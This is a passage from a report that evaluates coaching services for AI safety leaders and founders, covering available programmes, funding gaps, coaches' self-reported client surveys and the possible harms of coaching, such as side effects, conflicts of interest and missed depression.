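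A participant would have spent 24 hours in these sessions. If the group divided the time equally, it would have spent about two and a half to five hours on each person's problems. That is less than the six hours in Glass's programme, although founders can also learn from each other's problems. The organisers reported that people often ended up preferring the group format to individual coaching, despite expecting the opposite.

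Only people with authority over a whole organisation of at least three people could join, which ruled out most team leads. Participants could pay whatever they wanted. The organisers suggested £50 a session, or £600 in total, and preferred everyone to pay something because they thought clients who paid nothing were less committed.

The organisers also planned a better evaluation than most coaches attempt. Participants would complete questionnaires before and after the programme, rate each session and give an interview at the end. The organisers hoped to have employees rate their leaders' management before and after, too. They worried that coaches can produce moments of insight and a feeling of progress without improving anyone's performance, and employees' ratings are a sensible check on that.

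They do not appear to have published any results. Higher ratings would have proved little without a control group, but it would have been useful to know if leaders reported great progress that their employees had not noticed.

At Leaders in Tech's *AI Leadership Retreat*, about 12 people spend four days together in California and later join three two-hour video calls. They meet in "T-groups", small groups in which people tell each other how their behaviour comes across. Stanford's business school has long used this method in a popular course. The participants all have influential jobs connected with AI, and they include funders, policymakers and people from the media, but the retreat does not focus on AI. The organisers scheduled one retreat for 1 to 4 December 2026 and another for late January 2027.

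The retreat might suit a founder who doesn't know how she comes across to others. It is less useful for a founder who has to deal with a specific problem in her team next week. Admission is by invitation only. The testimonials are very enthusiastic, but people who have just spent four intense days together are likely to be, whether or not they become better leaders.

Other services work with the whole team. Severin, a coach and communication trainer, offers AI safety organisations neutral help with conflicts for €10 to €100 an hour, depending on their budget. The offer also includes preventive work, such as feedback training and advice on how a team makes decisions. If two researchers have stopped speaking to each other, mediation may help sooner than coaching their lead, because a mediator can hear both sides and the lead's coach normally hears only one.

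RAISEimpact, a consulting programme run by the careers organisation Successif, helps leaders of AI safety organisations identify and change what is holding their organisation back. It may be better than coaching when the problem is structural, for instance when nobody knows who can approve a new project.

The table covers the services for which at least some details are public.

| Service | Format | Price to the client | Intended clients | Latest known status |
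| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glass's *TRAILBLAZERS* | Six individual sessions | Up to 75% of £1,259 | Women working on global problems | Ran from January to March 2025 |
| High Impact Leadership Coaching | 12 group sessions | Voluntary; £50 a session suggested | Founders and senior directors in EA | Began in October 2023; no later group announced |
| Leaders in Tech's retreat | Four days, then three video calls | Free; originally $9,450 | Invited leaders connected with AI | Retreats scheduled for December 2026 and January 2027 |
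| Severin's conflict support | Mediation and training for teams | €10 to €100 an hour | AI safety teams | No closing date given |
| RAISEimpact | Consulting for leadership teams | Not published | AI safety organisations | Received a grant in June 2025 |
| Salter's founders' programme | Individual mental health coaching | Not published | Founders of EA charities | Closed to new clients |

*Advisors*, a directory of people who offer free calls about AI safety, listed 19 active services in March 2026. Fifteen gave advice on careers or ways to contribute, and only one, Sync Coaching, offered to improve how teams work together. People entering the field therefore have many more free advisers to choose from than people leading teams.

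New team leads inside larger organisations have the fewest of these services open to them. The group programme excluded them, the retreat is for more senior people, and Glass's programme was only for women and has ended. They can still hire an individual coach, but they will probably have to find one themselves or rely on their employer.

### Support that comes with a fellowship or an incubator

Trainees at MATS get a form of coaching without looking for it. Research managers meet them regularly, help with their projects, and introduce them to people who can advise them on careers or founding an organisation. This support mixes coaching with mentoring and project management, and it ends with the programme, usually well before trainees become team leads.

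Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, helps founders to launch organisations and existing organisations to grow. In 2026 it ran a three-month residency with Kairos, which also develops people for the field, for 15 to 30 people who wanted to manage projects and organisations. Residents worked on their own projects with mentors and one-to-one support. For someone who has never run anything, a real project with an experienced adviser is probably a better start than coaching, because they don't yet have any management work to discuss with a coach.

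Zurek names several other incubators for AI safety founders, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures. An incubator can conveniently offer coaching because it knows its founders and when they are likely to need help. But it also influences their future funding, so a founder may hesitate to tell the incubator's own coach that she is thinking of giving up. An outside coach who reports nothing to the incubator would avoid this problem.

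Experience at MATS suggests that such programmes should make coaching optional. MATS trainees who were required to attend seminars rated them lower than later groups did when attendance was optional. The later seminars may also have been better, but people who choose coaching are at least likely to have something they want to work on.

### Donors who leave it to incubators

Salter's programme costs about $80,000 a year. Salter easily raised the first money to show that the idea worked, but couldn't find anyone to fund it permanently. New founders have little money and are reluctant to spend it on themselves. Donors who fund mental health care prefer poorer countries, where a dollar helps more people. Donors who fund the EA community's shared services don't want to decide which service founders should use. They think incubators should pay, while the incubators think donors should.

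Salter's best coach, who costs about $33,000 a year, considered leaving because she doubted that the job would exist in two years. The founders she supports have combined budgets in the tens of millions of dollars. Even if the total were only $20 million, the whole programme would cost 0.4% of it. The charities could evidently afford the coaching between them, but nobody with a budget thinks it is their job to pay for it.

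Salter would prefer to compete for customers or to charge by results. Charging by results would require someone to measure them, and a coach paid for each solved problem would have a reason to pick clients who were likely to recover anyway. A commenter suggested that ordinary grants already do something similar, since a project gets a small grant first and a renewal if it goes well. Salter got the first grant but not a renewal.

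Raising money may be easier in AI safety than in global health or animal welfare, the focus of most charities from AIM, the incubator Salter worked with. 80,000 Hours reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks and related threats in the coming years. Even with more money available, it would still be an open question who should pay for the coach.

In *Transformational Coaching for AI Alignment Researchers*, Lucas asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund to pay for three months of individual coaching for 15 to 20 researchers whose employers offered no such support. Lucas raised nothing. Donors may have doubted this particular proposal because it promised only feedback, testimonials and clients' reflections as evidence of success, and because Lucas had coached just 20 people in the previous three years. One failed appeal can't show that donors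 reject coaching in general, but it fits Salter's experience.

### The grants that funders have made

The EA Meta Fund gave $24,000 to Bye's EA Coaching in 2020, about 5% of what it awarded in that grant round, according to EA Funds' *March 2020* (2020). The fund was mainly supporting young projects, partly to learn what worked.

Larger grants have gone to consulting and training. Good Ventures' *Successif* (2025) lists $227,000 for RAISEimpact, on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures also lists $500,000 for Speculative Technologies to run a 15-week training programme for AI safety leaders. Neither is strictly coaching, but both address many of the same problems. Grantmakers may find it easier to justify a programme that changes a whole organisation or teaches a group than private coaching sessions they will never hear.

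Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a much bigger funding round of $13.1 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. Most of the money went to fellowships and job placements, and coaching was one of several minor categories. The round covered many causes, with global health the most common, so it is weak evidence of how much money there is for coaching in AI safety.

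Coefficient Giving compared the career advising programmes in that round by how many people they would help into high-impact careers per dollar. Coaching a researcher who already leads an alignment team would score zero by that measure, even if it made her whole team more productive, because it moves nobody into the field. A coach who wants this kind of grant would have to demonstrate an effect on the team's work or on how long people stay, and the trials of managers showed that this is hard to do.

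### Free coaching, and coaching the employer buys

Coaches sometimes bear the cost themselves. In *Business Coaching/Mentoring For EA Organisations*, the chief operating officer of a London coaching firm offered its services free to leaders of EA organisations. Some charities seem to have wanted such help. A group that supports animal charities surveyed about 20 of them on what volunteer help they needed, and five chose individual management coaching or mentoring as one of their three most urgent needs, from more than 100 options.

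One reader worried that the firm's coaches were used to clients who want growth and profit, while EA leaders pursue goals that are much harder to measure. This concern applies even more to AI safety research. Another reader asked for anonymous feedback from clients. The firm could point to its online reviews and to an analysis of clients' business figures that it admitted was a marketing piece.

Free help also depends on how long a coach can afford to give it. Clearer Thinking's *Will we fund "Business Skills Coaching for EA Orgs"?* quotes an applicant who asked for $44,000 to test group workshops for about ten leaders at a time. The applicant said that attention from an expert coach is the most effective way to develop practical business skills. The trials don't support this claim, since few have compared coaching with a good management course. But workshops would spread the cost of a coach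 across more leaders.

A salaried team lead's employer is the obvious buyer of coaching, because it gains if she manages better and can keep paying without a new grant each year. Independent researchers and new founders have no such employer. A funder could add a fixed sum for coaching or similar support to each founder's grant, so that the money doesn't come out of her charity's other work, and let her choose the provider.

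## What do coaches' own evaluations in this community show?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of coaching among AI safety researchers. The most direct evidence comes from coaches who surveyed their own clients. Two coaches in effective altruism have published unusually full results, but these are several years old and only some of the clients worked on AI safety.

In 2019, Lynette Bye published an evaluation of her first year and a half as a productivity coach. She had held more than 800 sessions with over 100 clients, most of whom had four to twelve 50-minute calls. About half of her clients at the time worked on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), mainly AI safety and policy. She continued to survey clients until early 2021.

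Barnett gave free coaching to leaders in effective altruism between November 2021 and February 2022. Nearly everyone had four sessions, totaling about six and a half hours. He planned to coach 15 people and got usable answers from 12. Of the other three, one never started, one had to stop partway, and one also worked with a second coach. Many of those who gave public testimonials worked for health charities or for groups that build the EA community. Neither Barnett nor Bye had a control group, although Barnett calls his project a trial.

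### Extra hours that few clients tracked

After every four sessions, Bye asked clients how many extra productive hours, or hours' worth of output, the coaching had given them in the past month. Across 48 answers, the average was 16.4 hours and the median was 12.5. The average is about 10% of a month of 40-hour weeks, which Bye found plausible. In her surveys from mid-2019 to October 2020, the average rose to 25 hours and the median to 20.

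The 48 answers may have come from fewer than 48 people. A client who stayed for 12 sessions could answer three times, but one who stopped after four could answer only once, so the average may give more weight to people who liked the coaching. The later rise may also partly reflect who answered, since about 81% of the clients who started in 2018 filled in a survey, compared with 43% of those who started in 2020.

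To answer the question, a client has to guess how the month would have gone without a coach. As a check, Bye later asked clients for their total productive hours before and after the coaching. The 24 clients who answered both times reported 28 more hours on average, close to the 25 that clients credited to coaching. But the increase includes any recovery from a bad month before coaching. New clients reported an average of 97 productive hours in the previous month. If their usual figure was 110, a return to normal would explain 13 of the 28 hours.

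Bye had raised regression to the mean herself in 2019, but she pointed out that some clients had been trying to solve their problems for a long time, and such problems are less likely to go away by themselves. She also worried that clients might feel social pressure to call her helpful, or might want to believe they had spent their time well.

Records of working time would settle some of this, but only two clients had tracked their hours both before and after coaching. In the research Bye looked at, the correlation between self-reports and objective measures was above 0.7 for things people measure often, such as course grades, and around 0.3 for things they rarely measure. For most clients, productive hours are in the second group. A weak correlation makes the answers a poor guide to which clients gained the most, but it doesn't mean that the average is too high, since some people may guess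 too low.

A reader asked for the result as a standardised effect size. Bye couldn't calculate one in 2019 because she had no figures from before the coaching. She made some up for fun and got 0.5 or 0.9, depending on how much she assumed clients' hours varied. Without real figures from before the coaching, we can't compare her 16.4 hours with the effects in the randomised trials.

In January 2021, Bye also asked readers of her blog how many extra productive hours it had given them. The 16 who answered reported an average of four hours a month. Some may have gained that much time by reading about productivity. But people may also name a few hours out of politeness when asked how much something they like has helped, and in that case the coaching figures would be inflated in the same way.

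The evidence on lasting benefits is more limited. In 2018, Bye wrote to 29 former clients who had stopped coaching at least two months earlier, and 15 replied. The next year she wrote to 11 who had stopped more than a year earlier, and three replied. Two more people answered when they returned for more coaching, so they probably viewed it favorably. These 20 people reported about 15 extra hours a month. If the 14 who didn't reply in 2018 had gained nothing, the average for all 29 would be about half what the replies suggested.

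Bye's January 2021 survey had a less favourable result. Fourteen former clients reported 11 extra hours a month, while eight current or recent ones reported 26. These were different people, so the gap doesn't prove that the benefit fades. Some who had stopped more than a year earlier said they no longer knew which improvements had come from coaching.

### A few very large answers

Both coaches also tried to estimate the benefit in money. Bye asked clients how large a grant would have to be for them to value it as much as their last four sessions. This amount is called the grant equivalent. MATS asked nearly the same question in summer 2023 about the five research and productivity coaches it employed for its trainees.

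| Clients surveyed | Answers | Average grant equivalent | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bye's, 2018–19 | 45 | $1,522 | $800 |
| Bye's, 2019–20 | 59 | $6,857 | $1,000 |
| Barnett's, 2021–22 | 12 | $5,879 | $2,000 |
| MATS trainees, summer 2023 | About 30 | $3,705 | $750 |

Among Bye's clients, the average more than quadrupled between the two periods, but the median rose by only a quarter. The later answers ranged from $80 to $100,000, and the highest makes up about a quarter of the total. In Barnett's survey, one answer of $30,000 makes up more than 40% of the total. Without it, the average would be about $3,700.

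Barnett's question about output has the same problem. He asked by what percentage coaching had changed the amount people accomplished in the past month. The average was 13%, the median was 5%, and one person answered 75%. Without that person, the average would be just under 8%.

The median is more useful to a lead deciding whether to hire a coach, because it is closer to what a typical client thought she got. A funder who pays for many clients has a good reason to use the average, because coaching that transforms one person's work and does little for the other 11 may still be worth the money. But then the case for funding it may depend on one person's answer to a hypothetical question. Barnett's programme cost about $27,000, or $2,250 for each of the 12 people. The average grant equivalent is well above that, and the median is slightly below it.

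The extreme answers are not necessarily mistakes. When MATS checked with the trainee who had answered $40,000, the trainee confirmed the figure and mentioned help with choosing projects, setting priorities and getting through difficulties. Avoiding a year on the wrong project could easily be worth $40,000, but we can't tell whether that happened, or whether the trainee would have chosen the same project after talking to a friend.

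### What a price reveals about output

A grant equivalent measures what coaching is worth to the client, which may have little to do with her output. A client who feels calmer after each session could reasonably give a high figure even if she gets no more done.

The figure also depends on how the person answering thinks about money. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the median trainee gained 10 productive hours from the programme's research managers, who had replaced the coaches, and valued their help at $1,000. The median mentor gained four hours but valued the help at $3,000. An hour of a senior researcher's time may well be worth more, but mentors may also care less about an extra $1,000. Some people may have imagined the money as a grant for their project, and $5,000 might seem small to a founder who usually applies for $100,000.

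Clients name much lower prices when they imagine paying themselves. Bye's later clients said that four sessions would have been worth $774 out of their own pockets, about a ninth of the average grant equivalent. Only 22 people answered that question, so part of the gap may come from who they were. Barnett's answers show a similar drop:

- As a grant, his coaching was worth an average of $863 an hour.
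- If people earned two to five times as much as they did, they would have paid $395 an hour.
- In an optional question that did not mention a higher income, the average was $132.50 an hour.

The highest figure is more than six times the lowest, for the same coaching. People generally want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and charity leaders may not have much to spend. The lowest figure is close to the $125 a session that Bye charged in 2019, so some people may have named a normal price for coaching. Barnett warns readers not to take the valuations literally. Willingness to pay is useful for setting a price, but employers can't infer much about research output from it.

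### Clients who come back

Bye gives more weight to what clients do than to what they write in surveys. Of those who signed up for the usual four calls, 93% completed them. About 52% continued after that, and 16% had more than 12 sessions. The busy people who continued evidently found the first sessions useful or pleasant enough to spend more time on coaching.

Subsidies probably don't explain why clients continued after the first four sessions. Although 80% of clients received one, those who paid the full rate continued as often as the others. But Bye acknowledges that clients may have stayed because they enjoyed coaching rather than because it increased their output.

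A client's decision to stop is just as hard to interpret. Someone who leaves after four calls may have solved her problem or given up on the coach. When a reader asked about the 7% who left earlier, Bye replied that she had no survey data from them. She said a few had been ill and a few more had decided they didn't need productivity coaching. She assumed the rest hadn't thought it worth continuing.

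More of Barnett's clients said they were interested in paid coaching than had started it by April 2022. Eleven of the 12 wanted to continue, ten were interested in paying something, and four in paying the full price. Six had begun paid sessions by that date, some at a reduced rate. Others may have started later, and half is a respectable share of people who had originally accepted free coaching.

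Recommendations also look weaker on closer inspection. Bye reported that 92% of 26 clients would recommend her, counting any score of at least seven out of ten. A reader objected that this threshold was too low and asked for the Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of people who answer nine or ten minus the percentage who answer six or less. It was 39. Together, the two figures imply that 12 clients, fewer than half, answered nine or ten, 12 answered seven or eight, and two gave a lower score. In the January 2021 survey, which also went to people who had stopped coaching, the Net Promoter Score was 9.

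### Benefits of twice the cost

Of the two coaches, only Bye compared total benefits with total costs. Her best guess in 2019 was that her coaching had produced at least $720,000 of benefit at a cost of $370,000. To calculate the benefit, she estimated the hours clients had gained, subtracted the time they spent in sessions, and multiplied the remainder by the value of their time. She took that value from an 80,000 Hours survey of how much organisations thought their staff were worth. Most of the cost was her own time, which she valued as that of a junior employee at an EA organisation, using the same survey.

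80,000 Hours suggested that its survey probably overstated the value of people's time. Bye expected this error to cancel out because it affects both the benefit and the cost, but it cancels only in part because some of the cost was cash. If $70,000 of the cost was cash, which is what she received from grants and clients in 2018, and the survey's values were four times too high, the benefit would be $180,000 and the cost $145,000. The coaching would still be worthwhile, but only just.

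An error in the number of extra hours would matter more, because it affects only the benefit. If clients gained half as many hours as Bye assumed, the benefit would be less than $360,000, and coaching would no longer cover its cost. Self-reports could easily be wrong by that much. In the randomised trials, colleagues and assessors saw about half the benefit that coachees reported.

Bye considers her estimate conservative because it leaves out the benefit of better priorities, which she thinks is the larger part of her impact. She suggests that the right priorities can make an hour of work two to ten times as productive. Her clients also seem to think priorities matter, since in January 2021 they cited prioritisation more than twice as often as working more. But her survey question asked about extra hours "or hours' worth of output", so some clients may already have counted the benefit of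 better priorities. She concluded that the coaching could have returned anywhere from no net value to ten times its cost, and that range reflects the evidence better than the best guess does.

### Surveys of AI safety trainees

The MATS surveys are newer, and everyone in them was working on AI safety. The coaches helped with career plans, priorities, procrastination and communication with mentors. But the respondents were learning to do research, so the surveys provide little evidence about whether coaching helps someone lead a team.

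In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 trainees met a coach at least once. Those who answered the survey estimated that they gained 22 productive hours on average over eight weeks. The median was eight hours, or about four a month, which is a third of the median in Bye's first survey. The trainees also had less coaching. Ten of them used half of the coaches' hours, which left the other 39 with about two hours each. Gaining eight hours from two hours of meetings would be a good return if the trainees' estimates were right.

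MATS also asked whether a mentor with enough time could have provided the same help. About 15% of trainees thought a mentor could have provided nearly all of it, 50% some of it, and 35% little or none. More than half doubted that their mentor would have given them more time if they had asked. A coach may therefore have partly substituted for a busy supervisor, much like the coach of the neglected charity manager Ryan described.

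In the same survey, MATS asked trainees the same question about its community manager, who helped with conflicts and personal problems, and the median answer was zero hours. This isn't a close comparison, because many trainees had hardly used that service, but it suggests that they don't always report a benefit out of politeness.

In the following cohort, the median trainee reported accomplishing 10% more because of the research managers. The 10 extra hours would be only about 2.5% of the working time in a ten-week programme. Better choices about what to work on could account for the rest of the gain, or people may simply have favoured round numbers. Rocket and colleagues report that the median mentor also estimated a 10% gain, with only four extra hours.

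Barnett's newer results come from a 2023 programme in which he trained nine coaches, eight of whom finished. Their clients said that coaching had increased what they accomplished by 16.5% on average, compared with 13% for Barnett's own clients in the earlier survey. New coaches may be about as good as an experienced one, which would fit the trials' weak evidence that qualifications matter, or the survey question may be unable to distinguish good coaching from mediocre coaching.

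The 25 long surveys behind that figure came from a pool of roughly 50 clients, and Barnett recognised that satisfied clients were probably more likely to fill in a long form. He had planned to phone some clients at random to check the quality of the sessions, but ran out of time.

Leaving aside the extreme answers, a typical client in these surveys believed coaching had increased her output by 5% to 12%. The true increase is probably smaller, because nobody subtracted the progress clients would have made anyway. Even a 3% increase would be worth having if it lasted, since it equals more than an hour of a 40-hour week, but it would be too small for the client or her colleagues to notice reliably.

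### Requests for a control group

A reader suggested that Bye could follow up people she had no time to coach and compare their productive hours with those of her clients. She replied that there were no such people, because she tried to take everyone she thought she could help. She added that paying clients would tolerate only a limited number of questions. Her first point rules out this comparison, but she could still have used a waiting list.

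One reader of Barnett's evaluation, also a coach, doubted that the effects of about seven hours of coaching would last more than a month. Barnett replied that he was more comfortable claiming a benefit during the coaching than predicting one afterwards. The same reader thought someone else should have done the evaluation. Barnett liked the idea but worried that an outsider might choose unsuitable measures and that the results might harm his practice. That concern is fair for a single number such as hours worked, but clients would learn more from a measure the coach hadn't chosen.

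He also proposed asking other people whether a client had become easier to work with. None of the newer evaluations seems to have done this.

Other programmes in this field have similar gaps in their evaluations. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes that bring people into AI safety, including MATS. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Bye, who worked almost alone, disclosed more about her missing answers than most of these much larger organisations.

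Thomas-Walters recommends comparing the applicants a programme accepted with those who narrowly missed a place. This suits programmes that score and reject hundreds of applicants, but few coaches do that. Some readers wanted the programmes to go further and randomise admission. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away, that weaker trainees would waste scarce mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

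These objections are much weaker for coaching. A coach who randomised the starting dates would turn nobody away and would not affect who gets a research job. The group that started later would lose a month or two of coaching, and their teams could rate them before it began.

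## Can coaching do harm?

The average outcome in a trial can improve even if some coachees end up worse off. In 2023, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues still thought it unclear whether coaching can have unintended negative consequences. Surveys of coaches and coachees suggest that such effects are common but mostly mild and short-lived.

Most research on the negative effects of coaching comes from a few people in Germany. *A literature review on negative effects of coaching* (Schermuly and Graßmann, 2019) covers nine articles. According to the Institute of Coaching's *What can go wrong in coaching?*, Schermuly, Graßmann or both wrote eight of them.

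### Side effects in coaching that succeeds

Schermuly and Graßmann (2016), in *Die Analyse von Nebenwirkungen von Coaching für Klienten aus einer qualitativen Perspektive*, use "side effect" for a harmful or unwanted consequence that coaching directly causes without anyone intending it. A side effect differs from failure, which means the client didn't reach the agreed goals. In their example, a specialist at a retailer wants to plan his next career step. Coaching succeeds in helping him see what he wants, but he then becomes unhappy in his current job. His unhappiness is a side effect, although it may eventually push him into a better job.

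How often people report side effects depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one survey, 17% of coaches said they had at some point seen unwanted effects in their clients. When researchers gave 123 other coaches a list of possible effects and asked about their last completed engagement, 57% reported at least one. Among 111 clients who had finished coaching in the past year, 68% reported at least one.

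| Side effect | Reported by coaches | Reported by clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower job satisfaction | 13% | 32% |
| Work seems less meaningful | 17% | 29% |
| Coaching raised problems that it couldn't deal with | 26% | 23% |
| Goals changed against the client's wishes | 17% | 23% |
| Performance fluctuated more | 13% | 20% |
| Worse relationship with the client's boss | 14% | 18% |
| Worse relationship with the client's own staff | 2% | 13% |
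| Dependence on the coach | 12% | 10% |
| Personal information reached other people | 1% | 6% |
| Lost job | 2% | 4% |
| New mental disorder | 2% | 2% |

Coaches rated most of the effects as weak and thought they lasted less than four weeks. Clients rated them as weak to moderate.

For a team lead, the most worrying difference is in damage to relationships with staff. Coaches rarely meet their clients' teams, so they could easily miss it. The two surveys covered different engagements, but in her dissertation, *Negative effects for coaching clients and coaches and implications for their prevention*, Graßmann also compared 29 clients with their own novice coaches. Clients and coaches reported about the same number of negative effects but disagreed about which ones had occurred. So if a coach noticed no harm, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

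None of these surveys had a control group, so coaching may not have caused all of the effects. Werk and Muschalla (2024), in *Effects and Side Effects in a Short Work Coaching*, asked 203 people about unwanted events after three sessions, including events that merely coincided with the coaching. About 60% of those without a mental illness and 67% of those with one reported at least one event. (The paper's discussion section reverses these figures.) But 30% of those without a mental illness mentioned bad developments in their lives generally, and most of the coaching took place during the pandemic. Researchers could separate the effects of coaching from unrelated events by asking the same questions of a coached group and a group on a waiting list.

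### Colleagues who expect the old behaviour

For their 2016 study, Schermuly and Graßmann also interviewed 19 coaches about one case each, and described the eight cases that best fitted their definition. These cases show how side effects arise, but not how common they are.

One client had just returned from parental leave and worked with her coach on appearing more confident. She was pleased at first, but her colleagues complained that she had become too sure of herself. She angrily told the coach he had made everything worse, and partly went back to her old behaviour. Another client learned to say no to her boss, which led to conflict until she explained herself to him. Schermuly and Graßmann point out that bosses and colleagues haven't been coached themselves and often don't know that the client has, so they keep expecting the old behaviour. A new lead could reduce this by telling her team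 what she is trying to change.

The client most like a new team lead was preparing for her first management job. She had always performed consistently, but during the coaching her performance fluctuated for four to six weeks. Her coach suspected she had concentrated too much on the topics from their sessions and lost focus on other things. A lead with a paper deadline next month might do better to start coaching afterwards.

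Clients who rated their relationship with the coach highly reported fewer side effects, both when first asked and eight weeks later, when 42 of the 111 answered again. Their motivation to change made no difference. As with the working alliance, the side effects may partly explain the ratings, since a client whose coaching led to a quarrel with her boss will probably like her coach less. Coaches also reported more side effects when they had covered more topics, which is a reason to focus on one or two problems.

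### Can an unhappy coachee simply leave?

De Haan and colleagues assumed in their 2026 trial that coaching would rarely harm people who had volunteered for it. Anyone who was disappointed could leave or change coaches, as one coachee did after the first session. They add that even psychotherapy seldom makes people worse, and that when it does, it is mostly in difficult cases after more than 20 sessions. They think someone who drops out has probably just chosen a good time to stop. Schermuly seems to disagree, since the subtitle of his book *Successful Business Coaching* (2019) mentions "preventable terminations".

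Their trial can't settle this, because only one person dropped out of the human coaching. They also acknowledge that in earlier trials, people harmed by coaching may have left before the final questionnaire. Leaving may have protected them, but it would also have hidden the harm from researchers.

In *Who will stay and who will go*, Beale, Overholser and colleagues put the dropout rate from psychotherapy at roughly 20% and note that dropouts have worse psychological and physical health. This counts against the idea that dropouts have usually got what they came for. It doesn't show that therapy harmed them, since people who are doing badly may find it harder to keep appointments. Some of the clients who left Lynette Bye's coaching early had also been ill.

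A more basic problem is that many clients with side effects don't want to leave. The 123 coaches rated their engagements as very successful overall, even though more than half of those engagements had side effects. Leaving also doesn't undo harm that has already happened, such as a quarrel with a boss. Some harms become apparent only when the coaching ends. One client in the 2016 study, who was preparing to manage more people, realised in her last session that she had come to depend on the coach. She felt as if someone had taken away her crutch, and she was less confident than before the coaching, but the coach couldn't extend the engagement.

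De Haan and colleagues are probably right that severe harm is rare among volunteers. Being free to leave protects people much less from the milder effects in the table, and it protects a lead even less if her employer insists on the coaching. About 10% of coaches named such pressure as a cause of side effects. Spacing out the last few sessions is a sensible safeguard against dependence, because the lead handles problems alone while she can still ask for help.

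### A coach who also knows the funder

In a small field, a coach may also advise the client's funder, coach her boss, or be friends with someone she wants to dismiss. Suppose a founder tells her coach that she may close her organisation, and six months later a grantmaker asks the coach what he thinks of her. He can keep the secret and still sound less enthusiastic than he otherwise would. If the founder expects this, she will hide her doubts, and the coaching will be of little use.

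Such overlaps existed in 2019, when Bye's clients included people at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and at the research organisations MIRI and DeepMind. She also expected two EA grant funds to pay for her clients' discounts. She wrote in her evaluation that confidentiality prevented her from publishing many details, but that prospective donors could email her for more. She may have meant only anonymous details or ones that clients had agreed to share, but in this field a coach's donor could easily be a client's donor too. The risk is inferred from these overlaps, and there is no sign that any of this harmed a client.

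The International Coaching Federation's 2020 code of ethics requires coaches to watch for conflicts of interest when they have several relationships with the same client or paying employer. They must resolve any conflict with the people involved, get professional help, or suspend or end the coaching. The code binds only the federation's members and credential-holders, and a coach might not consider a friendship a conflict.

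A lead should therefore ask before the first session whether the coach advises anyone on grants or hiring in the field. If so, the coach could promise in writing never to give an opinion on the lead, favourable or not. A promise to withhold only bad opinions wouldn't work, because people could then infer a bad opinion from the coach's silence. A coach from outside the field is safer for a conversation about leaving or closing down.

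### Private matters and unpublished research

About seven clients in the German survey (6%) said that personal information had reached others. Only about one of the 123 coaches reported this. The survey doesn't show who passed the information on, but clients evidently notice some leaks that coaches miss.

Under the federation's code, a coach must explain the limits of confidentiality to the client, and to any employer paying for the coaching, by the first meeting. Conversations with a coach generally lack the legal protection given to those with a doctor or lawyer, so a court could order the coach to reveal them.

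Many coaches discuss difficult cases with a supervisor, an experienced colleague who helps them reflect on their work. This is good practice and is expected under the code that the European Mentoring and Coaching Council shares with the Association for Coaching. But a second outsider may then hear about the client. AI safety is a small field, so the supervisor may recognize the client even if the coach leaves out her name. She can ask who the supervisor is and rule out anyone who works in AI.

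Research secrets usually belong to the employer, so the lead has no right to share them with a coach. A coach who works with people at two competing AI companies could carry an idea from one to the other without noticing, particularly if he knows the field well enough to find it interesting. He may also keep notes on an ordinary laptop. There seems to be no public case of AI safety research leaking through a coach, but people would rarely be able to trace such a leak.

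A confidentiality agreement between the coach and the employer helps, but it doesn't secure the coach's laptop. It is better for the employer to tell leads which subjects to keep out of coaching, such as unreleased model capabilities or ways around a model's safeguards.

### Steering someone towards worse research

Bye wrote that her work could do the most harm by changing people's priorities. This could make things worse if explicit reasoning led clients to poorer choices than intuition, or if they overlooked something crucial. She thought this was unlikely, partly because she asks clients how their plans could go wrong.

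Suppose a coach helps a lead's team get 10% more done, but also encourages her to swap a frustrating project for a clearer one that is worth 20% less. The team's work is then worth 12% less than before (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). She will probably still feel the coaching went well, because she is finishing more and worrying less.

A coach can have this effect without giving advice, because setting short-term measurable goals favours projects with quick results. The coach may also have strong views about which AI risks matter most, and show more interest when the client agrees.

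Nobody has measured how often coaching worsens research priorities. The nearest evidence is that 23% of the German clients said their goals had changed against their wishes, though these were mostly not research goals. The obvious safeguard is to keep coaching separate from decisions about what to research. A lead can use coaching to work out why she dreads a project, then ask two researchers who know the area, at least one of whom disagrees with her, whether to drop it.

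### Depression that looks like a productivity problem

A researcher who can't concentrate, puts off writing and has stopped enjoying her work may need a better schedule, or she may be depressed. A coach can't tell which from the problems people bring to coaching. About half of the 203 people Werk and Muschalla studied had a mental illness. Workload was the topic for 30% of both groups, and difficulties with other people were the topic for 37% of those with an illness and 36% of those without.

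Werk and Muschalla cite two studies of life coaching in which 26% and 52% of participants had clinically relevant symptoms. If executive coaching were similar, a coach with 20 clients would have about five to ten with such symptoms. The proportion may well be lower among people who have just been promoted.

Graßmann, Diller and Jonas (2020), in *Welche Strategien nutzen Coaches bei herausfordernden Klienten*, asked 99 coaches about their most difficult client. Fifty-five thought the client had been mentally ill before the coaching, and 25 of them named depression. These weren't proper diagnoses, and frustration probably influenced some of the answers, since about 60% of the coaches also saw psychopathic tendencies in that client. Eleven coaches said the coaching had ended early, in some cases because they referred the client to psychotherapy.

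Coaching can make depression worse if the client misses ambitious goals set in the sessions, since she may take each failure as proof that she is useless. It can also delay treatment, because a client who is "already working on it" may not see a doctor. And it can interfere with ongoing therapy. Werk and Muschalla give the example of a coach who teaches relaxation to someone whose therapist is deliberately exposing her to what she fears. They present these as dangers but did not observe them in their own study.

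Among participants with a mental illness, 20% felt dependent on the coach after only three sessions, compared with 4% of the others. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their progress towards their goals. So a mental illness is no reason to refuse someone coaching, but this coach was training as a psychotherapist and worked under an experienced one, and most coaches have neither that training nor that supervision.

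A coach without clinical training can ask every new client whether she has had lasting low mood or anxiety and whether she is in treatment. If she is, the coach and therapist can coordinate with her consent. The federation's code requires coaches to suggest another professional when the client is no longer getting value from coaching. A coach shouldn't automatically refer a client after a poor month, but if she has had several weeks of low mood, bad sleep and lost interest, the coach should suggest a doctor rather than a new to-do system. If a client mentions suicide, the coach should help her get urgent care at once.

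### Progress that only the coachee can see

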